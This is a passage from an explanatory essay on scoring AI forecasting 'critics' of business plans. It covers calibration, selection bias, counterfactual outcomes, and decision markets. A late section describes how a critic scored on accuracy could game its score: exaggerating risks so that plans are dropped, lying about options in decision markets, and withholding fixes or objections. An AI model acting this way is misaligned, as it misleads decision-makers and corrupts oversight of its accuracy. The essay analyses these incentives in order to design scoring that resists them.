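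To check calibration, the evaluator has to fit the line the other way round, with outcomes as a function of predictions. The two slopes are

- predictions on outcomes: covariance / variance of the outcomes
- outcomes on predictions: covariance / variance of the predictions.

The slope for outcomes on predictions multiplied by the slope for predictions on outcomes equals *R*². A calibrated predictor has a slope of 1 for outcomes on predictions, so its slope for predictions on outcomes equals *R*². Opus 5.5 had an *R*² of 0.49, but its slope for predictions on outcomes was 0.61. Its slope for outcomes on predictions was therefore 0.49/0.61, or about 0.80. When Opus 5.5 predicted a change of 1 standard deviation, the actual change averaged about 0.8, which suggests that its predictions were somewhat too large.

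Bansal and colleagues do not report the reverse slope, so the 0.80 is calculated from their rounded figures and has no margin of error. The same calculation gives slopes between 0.62 and 0.72 for the other four models. Running each idea only once adds noise to the outcomes, which lowers *R*² and the slope of predictions on outcomes but does not systematically change the reverse slope.

A board can make the same mistake when it reviews a critic. If it looks at its five worst overruns, it will usually find that the critic predicted smaller ones, and may conclude that the critic is too mild. It should instead look at the cases where the critic predicted a large overrun and compare those predictions with the actual results.

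It is less clear how well the other results apply to plans. Each idea was a single change to a program that ran for minutes, and the predictor saw the exact code. Asking for harmful ideas as well as helpful ones probably also widened the range of outcomes, which tends to raise *R*².

### Whether models know what they can predict

A critic with modest accuracy would still be useful if its confidence showed which of its predictions to trust. Sehwag and colleagues tested this with 405 questions about the results of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The 15 models had no web access, and all the experiments appeared in papers published after March 2025, to keep the results out of the training data. The models answered between 14% and 26% of the questions correctly. Human experts, answering questions in their own subfields, got about 20% right.

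Models and experts also rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. Experts were right about 5% of the time on questions they rated least feasible and about 80% of the time on those they rated most feasible. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave, and their confidence ratings were no more informative. Giving the models background knowledge chosen by experts raised their accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average and left their confidence roughly the same.

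This is a failure of discrimination. Sehwag and colleagues call it a failure of calibration, but a rating from 1 to 5 is not a probability. The models they tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, now have successors, and the newer model in the conjecture study ranked its chances better than guessing. An evaluator therefore needs to test whether a particular critic's confidence predicts its accuracy, and can start by comparing how often its most and least confident predictions come true.

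However, the models were more accurate on the questions that the human experts had rated as more feasible. Before seeing the critic's probabilities, the retailer's engineers could rate how foreseeable each predicted problem is from the plan. If the same pattern holds for plans, the critic's predictions deserve more weight where the engineers' ratings are high.

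## Tracking outcomes when the objection may have changed the plan

After reading objection A, the retailer allows 12 hours for the database copy instead of 6, and the switch finishes on Sunday night. Objection B was about the original plan, so this outcome doesn't show whether it was accurate. An evaluator who knows only that the critic predicted an overrun and that none occurred will mark the critic down, even though the critic may have helped prevent it.

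### The objection record

To score objections fairly, an organisation has to write down what happened between the objection and the outcome. The entry for B might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Plan version | Version 3, saved on 2 March, with a 6-hour copy |
| Objection and criterion | At 06:00 on Monday, at least one shop cannot take card payments through the new provider |
| Probability | 70% (base rate 40%) |
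| Decision | Go ahead with changes, 9 March |
| Changes and reasons | 12 hours for the copy, because of objection A; two extra engineers, because a colleague is on leave |
| What people did | The copy started on time and took 9 hours |
| Verdict | No overrun, according to the head of internal audit, who has not seen the critic's forecast |

The exact version matters because after a month of edits, nobody may remember which plan the critic read. Scoring B depends on whether the retailer's change to the plan affected the chance of an overrun, not on why the retailer made it. The reasons for the change help with the separate question of whether the critic deserves credit for it.

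A judge who knows that the critic gave a problem a 70% chance may treat a borderline case, such as one card terminal that was down for ten minutes, as confirmation. The judge should therefore see only the criterion and the logs. The judge may also infer from a criterion about overruns that somebody predicted one, so the evaluator can mix in criteria for problems that the critic thought unlikely.

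*Design Sketches* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, describes a related system called *reliability tracking*. Software would collect and date a public figure's past statements and sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises. A language model would check the factual claims against primary sources, the predictions against later events and the promises against what the person did. Users would see a separate rating for each kind of statement. Forethought also suggests a version for use within an organisation, so that staff know whose predictions are worth listening to. It estimates that assessing one person would cost between cents and hundreds of dollars.

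The proposal is a sketch, although early prototypes exist. Forethought expects difficulties with vague claims, disputed facts and people who delete statements that later look wrong. An organisation can avoid much of this by agreeing criteria in advance and keeping a record that nobody can delete. But the design compares each prediction directly with what happened later and leaves out the decision in between, so it would count B as a miss.

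### What each outcome reveals

**The plan goes ahead unchanged.** The evaluator can score B as usual if the plan really was unchanged. Staff who have read B may cancel their leave or start the copy early without editing the document, so the record needs a field for what people did.

**The retailer revises the plan.** The outcome alone is now weak evidence about B, but measurements taken while the plan is carried out can provide more. The copy took 9 hours, so under version 3 it would have run 3 hours over its allowance. That supports the reason for B, although the shops might still have opened on time if later steps had 3 hours to spare. The revision may not affect objection C, since a longer copy window probably doesn't change how many card payments fail. An engineer who hasn't seen the outcome should judge whether it does. The critic can also give a new probability for the revised plan,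 which the outcome will test directly.

An objection is *self-defeating* if it leads people to prevent the problem it predicts. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) gives the example of a model that predicts which patients will soon be readmitted to hospital. Doctors who trust it schedule more follow-up appointments for high-risk patients. If the appointments work, fewer of those patients return, and the model seems to have overestimated their risk. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) warns against the same mistake in judging prediction markets. When a market gives a candidate an 85% chance and the candidate loses, the price may have been wrong, or it may have made the candidate's supporters complacent.

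Conditional predictions avoid part of this problem. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives an example in which a government imposes social distancing whenever a forecaster puts the chance of many Covid cases above 50%. Distancing always works, and without it cases always surge. No single probability can be right, because a high one leads to few cases and a low one to many. The forecaster can still be right by predicting many cases without distancing and few with it. However, the government will then choose distancing, so nobody will observe what happens without it. A critic can likewise be right by wording an objection conditionally, but if the plan changes, nobody will observe how the original would have turned out.

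**If the retailer drops the plan,** an expert can still settle objection A from the trial log, but nobody can settle B or C. Counting the dropped plan as a disaster avoided would assume the objections were right, and it would give the critic a reason to get plans dropped.

**The objection helps cause the problem.** Suppose the managers read B, decide that the switch will fail and move their best engineers to another project. The switch then overruns. The original plan assumed those engineers would work on the switch, so moving them changed the plan, and the outcome doesn't test B. An evaluator who compares only the documents will miss this, because the written plan is unchanged and the prediction looks correct.

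Such an objection is *self-fulfilling*. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) contrasts the readmission model with models that predict death. Doctors may use these predictions to judge whether further care is futile. If they withhold care because a model predicted death, the patient is more likely to die.

Accuracy can even improve while the predictions do harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with terminal cancer. It uses a model to predict who will survive for six months and treats only patients with good prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, so they no longer get radiotherapy, even though theirs are the tumours that respond to it. They now die sooner, which widens the gap in survival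 between the two groups, so the model separates survivors from non-survivors better than before.

Conversely, if doctors start treating high-risk patients and the treatment works, the model's discrimination falls. van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove, for a simple setting, that a model which is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has not changed outcomes. If plans given a 60% risk warning failed 60% of the time before managers saw the warnings, and still do now that managers act on them, the managers' actions haven't lowered the failure rate. This result applies to all plans taken together, whatever the managers did with them. Among plans that went ahead unchanged, an evaluator should still hope for good calibration.

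### How dropped plans distort the record

*Selective observation* means seeing outcomes only for the plans that went ahead. Suppose a critic gives each of 50 plans a 60% chance of failure and is right on average, so 30 would fail if all went ahead. The managers drop 40 and keep the 10 with the weakest objections, and three of those 10 fail.

| | Plans | Failures if carried out | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
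| Kept | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| Dropped | 40 | 27 (never observed) | 67.5% |
| All | 50 | 30 | 60% |

The evaluator sees only the top row and concludes that when the critic gives a plan a 60% chance of failure, the real chance is 30%. With ten plans, luck could explain the gap, since three or fewer would fail about 5% of the time even if the true failure rate were 60%. With 100 kept plans and the same proportions, the evidence of overconfidence would look overwhelming, but it would still be wrong to conclude that the critic was overconfident.

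The distortion arises because the managers could tell strong objections from weak ones, even though the critic gave them all the same 60%. If the managers had kept ten plans at random, about six would have failed. The critic's fault is poor discrimination, since it gave the same number to plans that the managers could tell apart.

If managers choose plans only by the critic's stated probability of failure, a calibrated critic will still look calibrated on the plans that go ahead. Suppose it gives some plans an 80% chance of failure and others 40%, and the managers drop every plan at 80%. About 40% of the remaining plans will fail, as the critic predicted, but the evaluator learns nothing about the 80% warnings. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) describes this pattern in hospitals. Doctors give preventive treatment to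 patients with high predicted risk, so the untreated patients available for checking the model mostly have low predicted risk. The paper's simulations also examine how too much trust in a model can delay the discovery that it has got worse.

Recalibrating on the kept plans makes matters worse. An evaluator who corrects the critic's 60% to 30% may persuade the managers to go ahead with plans like the 40 they dropped, about two thirds of which would fail. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove an extreme version of this for models like those lenders use. If a lender retrains its model only on applicants the model accepted, the result can be as far from the right answer as the range of possible models allows. This can happen even if the model doesn't affect anyone's behavior.

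### What the record shows without assumptions

The evaluator knows that 3 of the 50 plans failed and 7 succeeded. If none of the other 40 would have failed, the failure rate is 3/50, or 6%. If all 40 would have failed, it is 43/50, or 86%. The true rate is somewhere in that range, which includes both the critic's 60% and the 30% that made the critic look overconfident.

The range is 80 points wide because the managers dropped 80% of the plans. A record of 5,000 plans with the same proportions would give the same range, so collecting more of the same data doesn't narrow it. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) use this approach, which goes back to the economist Charles Manski, to study the accuracy and fairness of algorithms. Without assumptions about how people selected the observed cases, the data give a range.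 To get a single answer, they have to assume that selection is unrelated to the outcome among cases with the same recorded features.

A weaker assumption can still narrow the range. Suppose people who know the business agree that between 50% and 80% of the dropped plans would have failed. That adds between 20 and 32 failures to the 3 observed ones, for a total failure rate of 46% to 70%. The critic's 60% falls within this range, which excludes 30%. This conclusion depends on the 50% and 80% estimates, so the evaluator should report them with it. Valdrighi and colleagues similarly set upper and lower limits on each unseen outcome and train their model against the worst case. In their lending experiments, the model performed nearly as well as one trained on all the outcomes.

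### Letting some plans proceed at random

The most dependable remedy is to let chance decide for some of the plans that managers would otherwise drop. Suppose the company picks 10 of the 40 at random and carries them out unchanged, and 7 fail. Each of the ten stands for four dropped plans, so the estimated number of failures among all 50 is

3 + 7 × 4 = 31, or 62%.

The margin of error is wide, roughly 42% to 82%, but it excludes 30%. The only assumptions are that the draw was random and that staff carried out the ten plans as seriously as any others. The second may fail if staff know that a plan is going ahead only as a test.

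Random selection leads to seven failures that the managers would have avoided, so it suits small plans that the company can easily reverse, such as a new shelf layout. The company can give cheap plans a 50% chance of proceeding and expensive ones a 5% chance, as long as it records those chances. It shouldn't use random selection for plans that could ruin it, so it will learn nothing about the accuracy of the critic's warnings on those plans.

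A gentler option is to hide the critic's objections from the managers for a random selection of low-stakes plans. The objections then can't become self-defeating or self-fulfilling, but the managers still choose which plans go ahead, so their choices can still bias the results. Hiding an objection isn't acceptable when it warns of serious harm.

Hiding objections at random also lets the company measure whether showing them improves its results. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluators should follow a prediction through to decisions and outcomes, because introducing a prediction system is itself a change of policy. They cite a large pilot study that randomly assigned caseworkers access to a tool that recommended programmes for jobseekers. The caseworkers largely ignored its recommendations. If managers ignore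 an AI system's objections in the same way, the objections are easy to score because they don't change the plan, but they are of no use to the company.

### Weighting by the chance of proceeding

Multiplying the seven failures by four is a simple case of *inverse probability weighting*. Each plan that went ahead counts as one divided by its chance of going ahead, so a plan with a 25% chance counts four times. For *N* plans,

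estimated failure rate = (1/*N*) × sum of (outcome / chance of proceeding),

where the sum covers the plans that went ahead, and the outcome is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The evaluator can replace the outcome with the critic's Brier loss to estimate its mean score over all the plans.

If the company didn't use a random draw, the evaluator has to estimate each plan's chance of going ahead from recorded features, such as its cost and department. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) gives two conditions for this. Among plans with the same recorded features, those that went ahead must be as likely to fail as the others would have been if they had gone ahead. Every kind of plan must also have some chance of going ahead. The evaluator can use the data to partly test the second condition, but not to test whether the managers relied on something that wasn't recorded.

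The worked example shows what happens when these conditions fail. If nobody recorded how strong the objections were, all 50 plans look alike, and each seems to have had a 20% chance of proceeding. Each of the three failures then counts five times, giving 15 out of 50, or 30%, the same rate as without weighting. If someone did record the strength, the evaluator will find that plans with strong objections never went ahead, so those plans have no outcomes to weight.

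Small chances of proceeding can also distort the estimate, because a plan with a 2% chance counts 50 times and one unlucky outcome can dominate. Ulichney and Coston reduce the damage from poor estimates by combining the weights with a model that predicts the error for each kind of case. They also adjust for differences between the recorded cases and those where people will use the predictions next. On intensive-care data, their estimates came closer to the true error than methods that corrected for only one of the two problems. The method is inexpensive, but it needs many more plans than most companies have.

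### Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

Ulichney and Coston also cite studies that exploit differences between decision-makers. Suppose the company randomly assigns 100 plans to two managers, 50 each. The strict manager keeps 10, as before, while the lenient one keeps 40, of which 22 fail. The overall failure rate for the lenient manager's plans must lie between 44% (22/50) and 64% (32/50). Because the plans were assigned at random, the strict manager's plans should have about the same overall rate, apart from sampling error. This narrows the range from 80 percentage points to 20, and neither manager has to approve a plan they think is unwise.

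This comparison works only if managers review plans assigned at random, or nearly so, because otherwise the lenient manager might get the easier plans. The two managers must also run plans equally well, which may not be true if the one who approves more has less time to supervise each plan. If every manager drops the same plans, the comparison adds no information.

### Staged trials

The retailer could switch 5 of its 100 shops to the new provider and wait a week before deciding about the others. This would give early evidence about objection C while risking only a small part of the potential loss. The critic should give a separate probability for the trial, because its earlier prediction was about all 100 shops.

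A trial is informative only if the problem would show up on a small scale. Five shops put little load on the payment system, and copying their records takes minutes, so a smooth trial provides almost no evidence about B. The retailer also has to choose representative shops, because picking the five with the best managers would reintroduce selective observation. Running two payment systems for longer adds cost, and the trial changes the plan, since staff will fix the problems they find.

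### Asking experts what would have happened

When none of these remedies is possible, the evaluator can ask experts to judge how the dropped plans would have turned out. The best evidence on this comes from medicine. Many cardiac arrest patients remain in a coma after doctors restart their hearts. If doctors think a patient will not wake up, the family often agrees to withdraw life support, and the patient dies. Nobody then knows whether the patient would have recovered, so the death doesn't show whether the prognosis was right or self-fulfilling.

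*Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,391 such patients at one American centre. Of these, 620 regained consciousness and left hospital alive, and 340 had a clearly poor outcome. The other 1,431 died after withdrawal of life support, or from organ failure or another cardiac arrest. The researchers treated the recovery potential of all 1,431 as uncertain, because doctors may also have limited treatment for those who died from organ failure or another arrest.

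The apparent recovery rate depends heavily on how one counts the uncertain group:

| Treatment of the uncertain group | Recovery rate |
|---|---|
| None would have recovered | 26% |
| Leave them out | 65% |
| All would have recovered | 86% |

To narrow this range, 38 experts working in groups of three or four spent 1,032 hours reviewing the 1,431 cases. Each expert independently estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued. At least one expert put the chance at 1% or more in 63.8% of cases, and all the experts who reviewed the case did so in 15.9%.

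The typical estimate was below 1%, so the 63.8% doesn't mean that most of these patients would have recovered. It counts every patient with at least one optimistic expert, so asking more experts about each case would have raised it. The share falls to 31.0% at a threshold of 5%, and to 14.2% at 10%. The disagreement among the experts is more informative. In nearly half the cases, their estimates fell on different sides of 1%, a threshold that Elmer and colleagues chose because an earlier survey had found it clinically important.

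The researchers also included 30 patients who had recovered, without telling the experts. The typical estimate for these patients was above 50%, and none was below the 25–50% band. This shows that the experts could recognise a recovery, although seeing these patients' information up to discharge probably made it easier. It doesn't show that patients given a 1% chance of recovery would have recovered 1% of the time. For the uncertain cases, the experts also knew that the patient had died, and they had gained their experience in hospitals where withdrawal prevents anyone from seeing the same outcomes.

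A company could copy and improve on this design by asking three outside engineers to estimate the chance that each dropped plan would have failed, and mixing in plans that went ahead, both failures and successes, with the outcomes hidden. The engineers should see only what was known when the managers decided, and not the critic's objections. Their estimates may still be worse than the doctors', because doctors see many similar patients while a company may change its payment system once a decade.

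### Keeping known outcomes and expert estimates apart

Evaluators should score expert estimates and known outcomes separately, rather than combine them into a single score. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) show why in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*. Using largely the same patients, they trained models to predict recovery. They scored the models against outcomes for the 1,068 patients whose outcomes were known, and against the experts' average estimates for the 1,429 whose outcomes were unknown.

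| Pull towards the experts in training | AUROC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Mean gap from experts, unknown outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Moderate | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| Strong | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |

All three models ranked the patients with known outcomes equally well. But the model trained only on those patients differed from the experts by an average of 41 percentage points on patients with unknown outcomes. The model with the strongest pull agreed closely with the experts because it gave almost everyone a low chance of recovery, including patients who recovered. Its Brier score on the patients with known outcomes was 0.407, far worse than the 0.218 it would have got by predicting their average recovery rate of 68% for each of them.

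Shen and colleagues point out that the experts' estimates may be wrong, so closer agreement with them isn't necessarily an improvement. An evaluator of a critic should likewise report a Brier score for plans that went ahead unchanged and a separate measure of agreement with experts for plans that managers dropped.

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025), in *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, found that good results on known cases also can't establish which way of filling in unknown outcomes is right. They trained ten models, each handling the unknown outcomes differently. On patients with known outcomes, the models performed almost identically, with AUROCs between 0.921 and 0.927. On the other patients, their predictions differed sharply. The model trained as if every withdrawal was correct gave 52.0% of those patients a recovery chance of 1% or less, compared with 0.6% for the model that used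 the most optimistic expert's estimate. For 19.6% of the patients, at least one model put the chance at 1% or less while another put it above 10%.

Two of the ten models used inverse probability weighting, and Schoeffer and colleagues explain that its assumptions fail here. Some patients had practically no chance of staying on treatment, and families told doctors things that never entered the data. Companies have similar problems because managers reject some kinds of plan automatically and decide others based on unrecorded conversations. An evaluator should therefore fill in the missing outcomes in several defensible ways and check whether the verdict on the critic stays the same.

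### Watching cases where treatment continued

A more direct way to test a poor prognosis is to find patients whose treatment continued despite it. In *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026) followed 101 patients at eight German hospitals who were still in a coma three days after a cardiac arrest. None had life support withdrawn in the first four weeks. A year later, 67.3% had died or were severely disabled.

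The researchers counted how many warning signs each patient had, such as missing eye reflexes or a severely abnormal brain recording. None of the 16 patients with at least two signs on their latest tests in the first 14 days recovered well. That supports the pessimistic prognosis, but with only 16 patients, the true chance of a good recovery could be nearly one in five. Warnings from the first week were less reliable. One of 15 patients with at least two signs recovered well, as did 5 of 18 with one sign. Doctors make most withdrawal decisions between about day 3 and day 10, so they often act before the warning is reliable.

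Excluding patients whose treatment ended early is also a form of selection. Goetze and colleagues checked the 39 patients they had excluded and found that their warning signs were at least as bad as those of patients who did poorly on continued treatment. A model fitted to the 101 patients gave 27 of the 30 excluded patients with complete data at least a 90% chance of a poor outcome. This makes it less likely that many of them would have recovered, provided the signs mean the same thing in both groups. The doctors also knew the test results, which may have affected the care they gave. Studies in South Korea and Italy, where treatment was rarely or never withdrawn, likewise found no good recoveries among patients with two of the recommended warning signs.

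Newer trials are designed to keep the forecast from determining the outcome. In the trial described in *Fever management with or without a temperature control device*, an outside physician gives the prognosis without knowing which treatment the patient received, and makes no recommendation about withdrawing life support. Under the rules of the study described in *Early Prediction of Neurological Outcome After Cardiac Arrest*, doctors should not withdraw treatment within 72 hours solely because of a poor neurological prognosis.

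A company can adopt similar rules. The critic would state its probabilities without recommending whether to go ahead, and managers would wait until a set date, such as the end of the next full-size rehearsal, before dropping a plan because of a prediction alone. They could still stop at once if a factual objection, such as a missing licence, proved true. Waiting costs money if the plan is going to fail, but the rehearsal may show whether the critic was right before the managers have to decide.

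## Why a critic scored on accuracy may still mislead the decision-maker

A critic that gains from a good score may consider which outcomes will never be observed when it chooses its probabilities. If it exaggerates an objection and the retailer drops the plan, nobody will find out that it exaggerated. A proper scoring rule doesn't prevent this, because it rewards honesty only in forecasts that someone eventually scores.

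Whether a critic gains by overstating or understating a risk depends on how evaluators score dropped plans. Suppose the critic believes an overrun has a 70% chance, the retailer drops any plan with a stated risk of 80% or more, and evaluators add up Brier losses only for plans that go ahead. If the critic honestly reports 70%, its expected loss is 0.21. It can avoid that loss by reporting 80%, which gets the plan dropped.

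Scoring the critic on its improvement over the 40% base rate can have the opposite effect. Suppose the retailer drops plans at 60%, and the critic's honest estimate is 70%. If the critic reports 70%, the retailer drops the plan and the critic scores zero. If it reports 59%, the plan goes ahead and the critic's expected score is 0.09 − 0.11², or about 0.08, so it does best by understating its objection.

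### When an AI system has this incentive

The incentive matters only if the score affects which critic the retailer ends up with. This happens when a developer trains the critic on the score, or when a company tries ten critics and keeps the one that scores highest. An evaluator who only reports the score to the board doesn't create this pressure.

Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists four ways in which a forecasting system could come to steer decisions:

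- It searches for the forecast with the best expected score.
- Something other than ordinary training selects it, such as competition between products.
- It learns from past cases that it could not influence, then behaves differently once its forecasts matter.
- Its developers build it by a method that doesn't rely on gradual, gradient-based adjustment.

Selecting the critic with the best accuracy score can favor one that misleads, even if no critic intends to. Among ten critics whose errors differ by chance, the best scorer may be the one whose errors happened to stop the plans that were hardest to predict.

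### Solar or wind

Chen and colleagues show how the incentive works in a *decision market*, which Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. The decision-maker opens one prediction market for each option, chooses the option with the best forecast, and cancels the markets for the others.

Suppose a company will invest in either solar or wind energy, whichever looks more likely to make a profit. An expert makes the last forecast and is scored on how much it improves on the market's previous forecast. The expert agrees with the market about wind but thinks it is far too optimistic about solar.

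| | Market's forecast | Expert's belief | Honest report | False report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that solar makes a profit | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Chance that wind makes a profit | 2/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 0 |
| Company's choice | | | Wind | Solar |
| Expert's expected gain | | | 0 | 2/9 |

If the expert is honest, the company chooses wind and cancels the solar market. The expert's valuable correction was to the solar forecast, so it earns nothing. The expert also gains nothing on wind, having only repeated the market's figure.

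If the expert says that wind cannot succeed, the company chooses solar. The expert thinks solar has a 2/3 chance of losing money, in which case lowering the forecast from 2/3 to 1/3 earns 2/3 of a point. If solar makes a profit, the expert loses the same amount. The expected gain is

2/3 × 2/3 − 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9.

This is twice the (*q* − *b*)² of the earlier section because Chen and colleagues use Brier's original scale.

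The expert doesn't care about solar power. The expert lies because they can profit from the market's mistake about solar only if the company invests in solar. By the expert's own estimate, the lie lowers the company's chance of a profit from 40% to 33%.

The expert's record will still look excellent, because the solar forecast was honest and is the only one anyone scores. An expert who did this for years could be perfectly calibrated on the options the company chose, so a reliability diagram would not reveal the lies.

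Othman and Sandholm were the first to show that decision markets have this problem, in 2010. In one of their examples, which Hudson retells, an expert knows that one option has a 50% chance of a good outcome and another has a 25% chance. The expert expects a logarithmic loss of 0.69 if the decision-maker takes the better option and 0.56 if they take the worse one, which is easier to predict. The expert therefore claims that the better option has only a 20% chance, and the decision-maker takes the worse one. Othman and Sandholm proved that if the decision-maker always takes the best-looking option, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can remove the problem for a single expert.

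Hudson gives a medical example of the harm this could do. Extra care would cut a group of patients' risk of death from 90% to 20%. A system scored on accuracy does best by claiming that the risk with extra care would be above 90%. Doctors then withhold the care, and the system scores well because the patients' deaths are nearly certain and so easier to predict.

### Choosing at random

Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can strictly reward honest forecasts for every option only if the decision-maker has some chance of choosing each one. Suppose the company will never choose wind. Two experts who disagree only about wind then expect the same score from any given report, so the same report is best for both, even though it can't be honest for both.

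The company must also divide each score by the probability with which it chose the option. Suppose it takes the better-looking option 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time:

| | Honest report | False report |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing solar | 10% | 90% |
| Chance of choosing wind | 90% | 10% |
| Expected gain if the company chooses solar | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Expected gain if the company chooses wind | 0 | −0.32 |
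| Overall expected gain, without dividing | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Overall expected gain, after dividing | 0.22 | −0.10 |

Without the division, the expert can still expect a higher score by lying, because the company rarely tests the false claim about wind. Dividing makes the probabilities cancel, so the expert expects the same score as if the company had tried both options.

Chen and colleagues compare the company to an overworked teaching assistant who can mark only one question on each exam. Students will neglect the questions the assistant is unlikely to pick, unless those questions carry proportionately more marks.

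The previous section used random choice to recover missing outcomes. Here it has to deter the critic from giving misleading advice, so the critic must expect the decision-maker to act on the random choice. If a rejected plan is £500,000 worse than the alternative, a 1% chance of choosing it anyway costs £5,000 per decision on average. That may be a fair price for honest advice. But each score from a rejected plan chosen this way counts 100 times, as with inverse probability weighting, so the retailer needs far more decisions to judge the forecasts for rejected plans. Hudson raises the same difficulty for training AI systems, where very small probabilities require very large amounts of data.

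Hudson also doubts that people can commit to taking a sufficiently bad option. A board that has just read a convincing warning of bankruptcy will not adopt the plan because of a die roll. If the board exempts ruinous plans from the random draw, as it should, the critic can exaggerate about those plans without risk.

Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, used scoring rules of this kind to train software agents in a simulation, where a bad choice does no harm. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) still describes using prediction-market-like methods for real decisions as a hard problem.

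### Honest forecasts that still mislead

Random choice also addresses a problem that arises even when nobody lies. Suppose the retailer's final rehearsal is equally likely to go well or badly. The switch has a 50% chance of overrunning after a good rehearsal and a 90% chance after a bad one, or 70% overall. If the critic expects the retailer to go ahead only after a good rehearsal, it will forecast a 50% chance of an overrun if the switch goes ahead. A retailer that reads this as the risk of going ahead regardless of how the rehearsal goes will be too optimistic.

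Hanson calls this *decision selection bias*. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, he explains that it can arise when information that emerges after the market sets its prices influences the decision. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* takes a harsher view and compares decision markets to studies of vitamin D. People with high vitamin D levels have lower death rates, but they also tend to be richer and thinner, so researchers need randomised trials to isolate the vitamin's effect.

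If chance decided whether the switch went ahead, regardless of the rehearsal, the critic's honest forecast would be 70%. An easier remedy is to ask for the forecast after the rehearsal, just before the decision, so that little new information can arrive in between.

### Paying the critic in shares

A decision-maker who refuses to choose at random can still get honest advice, but less of it. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study a decision-maker who asks one expert for a recommendation and always follows it. They prove that a payment that gets the expert to recommend the best option can strictly reward honesty about only one feature of that option's outcome, its expected value to the decision-maker.

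Rewarding accuracy about anything else encourages experts to recommend predictable options. In one of their examples, the best option leads to any of *m* outcomes with equal probability, while a bad option always leads to the same poor outcome. Under a version of the Brier score in which higher is better, an honest expert expects a score of 1/*m* for recommending the best option and 1 for recommending the bad one.

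The solution is to give or sell the expert shares in the project, which pay more the better it turns out. To learn the expected value as well, the decision-maker offers shares at steadily rising prices. The expert buys until the next share costs more than it is worth. In a simple version, an expert who reports a value of *r* when the project turns out to be worth *y* receives

*r* × *y* − *r*²/2.

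The second term is the total price of *r* shares when the price rises evenly from 0 to *r*. If the true expected value is *m*, the expert does best by reporting *r* = *m*, which gives an expected payoff of *m*²/2. Suppose switching is worth £3 million on average and staying is worth £2 million. In millions, the expert's expected payoff is 4.5 for recommending the switch and 2 for recommending against it, so the expert gains more by recommending the option that is better for the retailer.

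An AI critic's share is a reward that rises with the value of the result. The retailer would learn which option the critic considers best and what that option is worth, but the critic would have no strict incentive to give an honest probability of an overrun.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* qualifies this result. It shows that a decision-maker can add a suitably scaled accuracy score to the shares and get honest forecasts for the chosen option too. If the critic earns 1% of the project's value plus up to £1,000 for accuracy, it might recommend a predictable option that is worth up to £100,000 less than the best one. A smaller bonus reduces this potential loss but gives the critic less reason to be accurate.

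Hudson objects that shares require the decision-maker to specify how much it values each outcome, which is often difficult. The retailer could instead rate the result afterwards, but Hudson points out that the outcome may change what the decision-maker wants or its ability to report those wishes.

### Why a critic should not profit from failure

Oesterheld and Conitzer extend the result to several experts, any of whom might have information that changes the decision. The decision-maker must then prevent every expert from profiting if the project fails, which includes not letting them *short-sell* shares (bet that their value will fall).

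A bounty for objections that come true is a bet of this kind. If the retailer pays £100 for every predicted problem that occurs, the critic earns the most when the plan goes ahead and fails. If the critic raised objection A, the retailer would allow 12 hours for the copy, making the overrun predicted in objection B less likely, so the critic has a reason to withhold A.

Proper scoring rules create a milder version of the same conflict. Once the critic has given B a 70% probability against a base rate of 40%, it gains 0.27 if the switch overruns and loses 0.33 if it doesn't. This is harmless unless the critic can affect what happens next. Suppose it has also found a repair that would cut the risk to 30%. If it reveals the repair and the evaluator still scores B, its expected gain falls from 0.09 to −0.15. If the evaluator instead cancels B because the plan has changed, the gain falls to zero,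 so in either case the critic expects a better score if it withholds the repair.

The retailer should therefore reward factual objections such as A as soon as someone confirms them, and the reward should be larger than what the critic could lose on its predictions. It could also ask a different system to suggest repairs and reward that system according to how well the plan turns out.

Oesterheld and Conitzer show that it isn't generally possible to pay critics by how much they change the decision-maker's mind without distorting their advice. Two pieces of evidence that imply the same expected value must earn the same expected score, even if only one of them changes the decision. They suggest basing an expert's pay on how much the information is expected to be worth before anyone sees it. A retailer might, for example, pay a higher fixed fee for a critic that can read its trial logs.

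### A critic with a stake in the decision

So far, we have assumed that the critic's only incentive is its score. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) considers an expert who also benefits if the decision-maker picks a particular option. In one example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park, or in a banquet hall if rain is likely. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may get a small kickback if the mayor chooses it.

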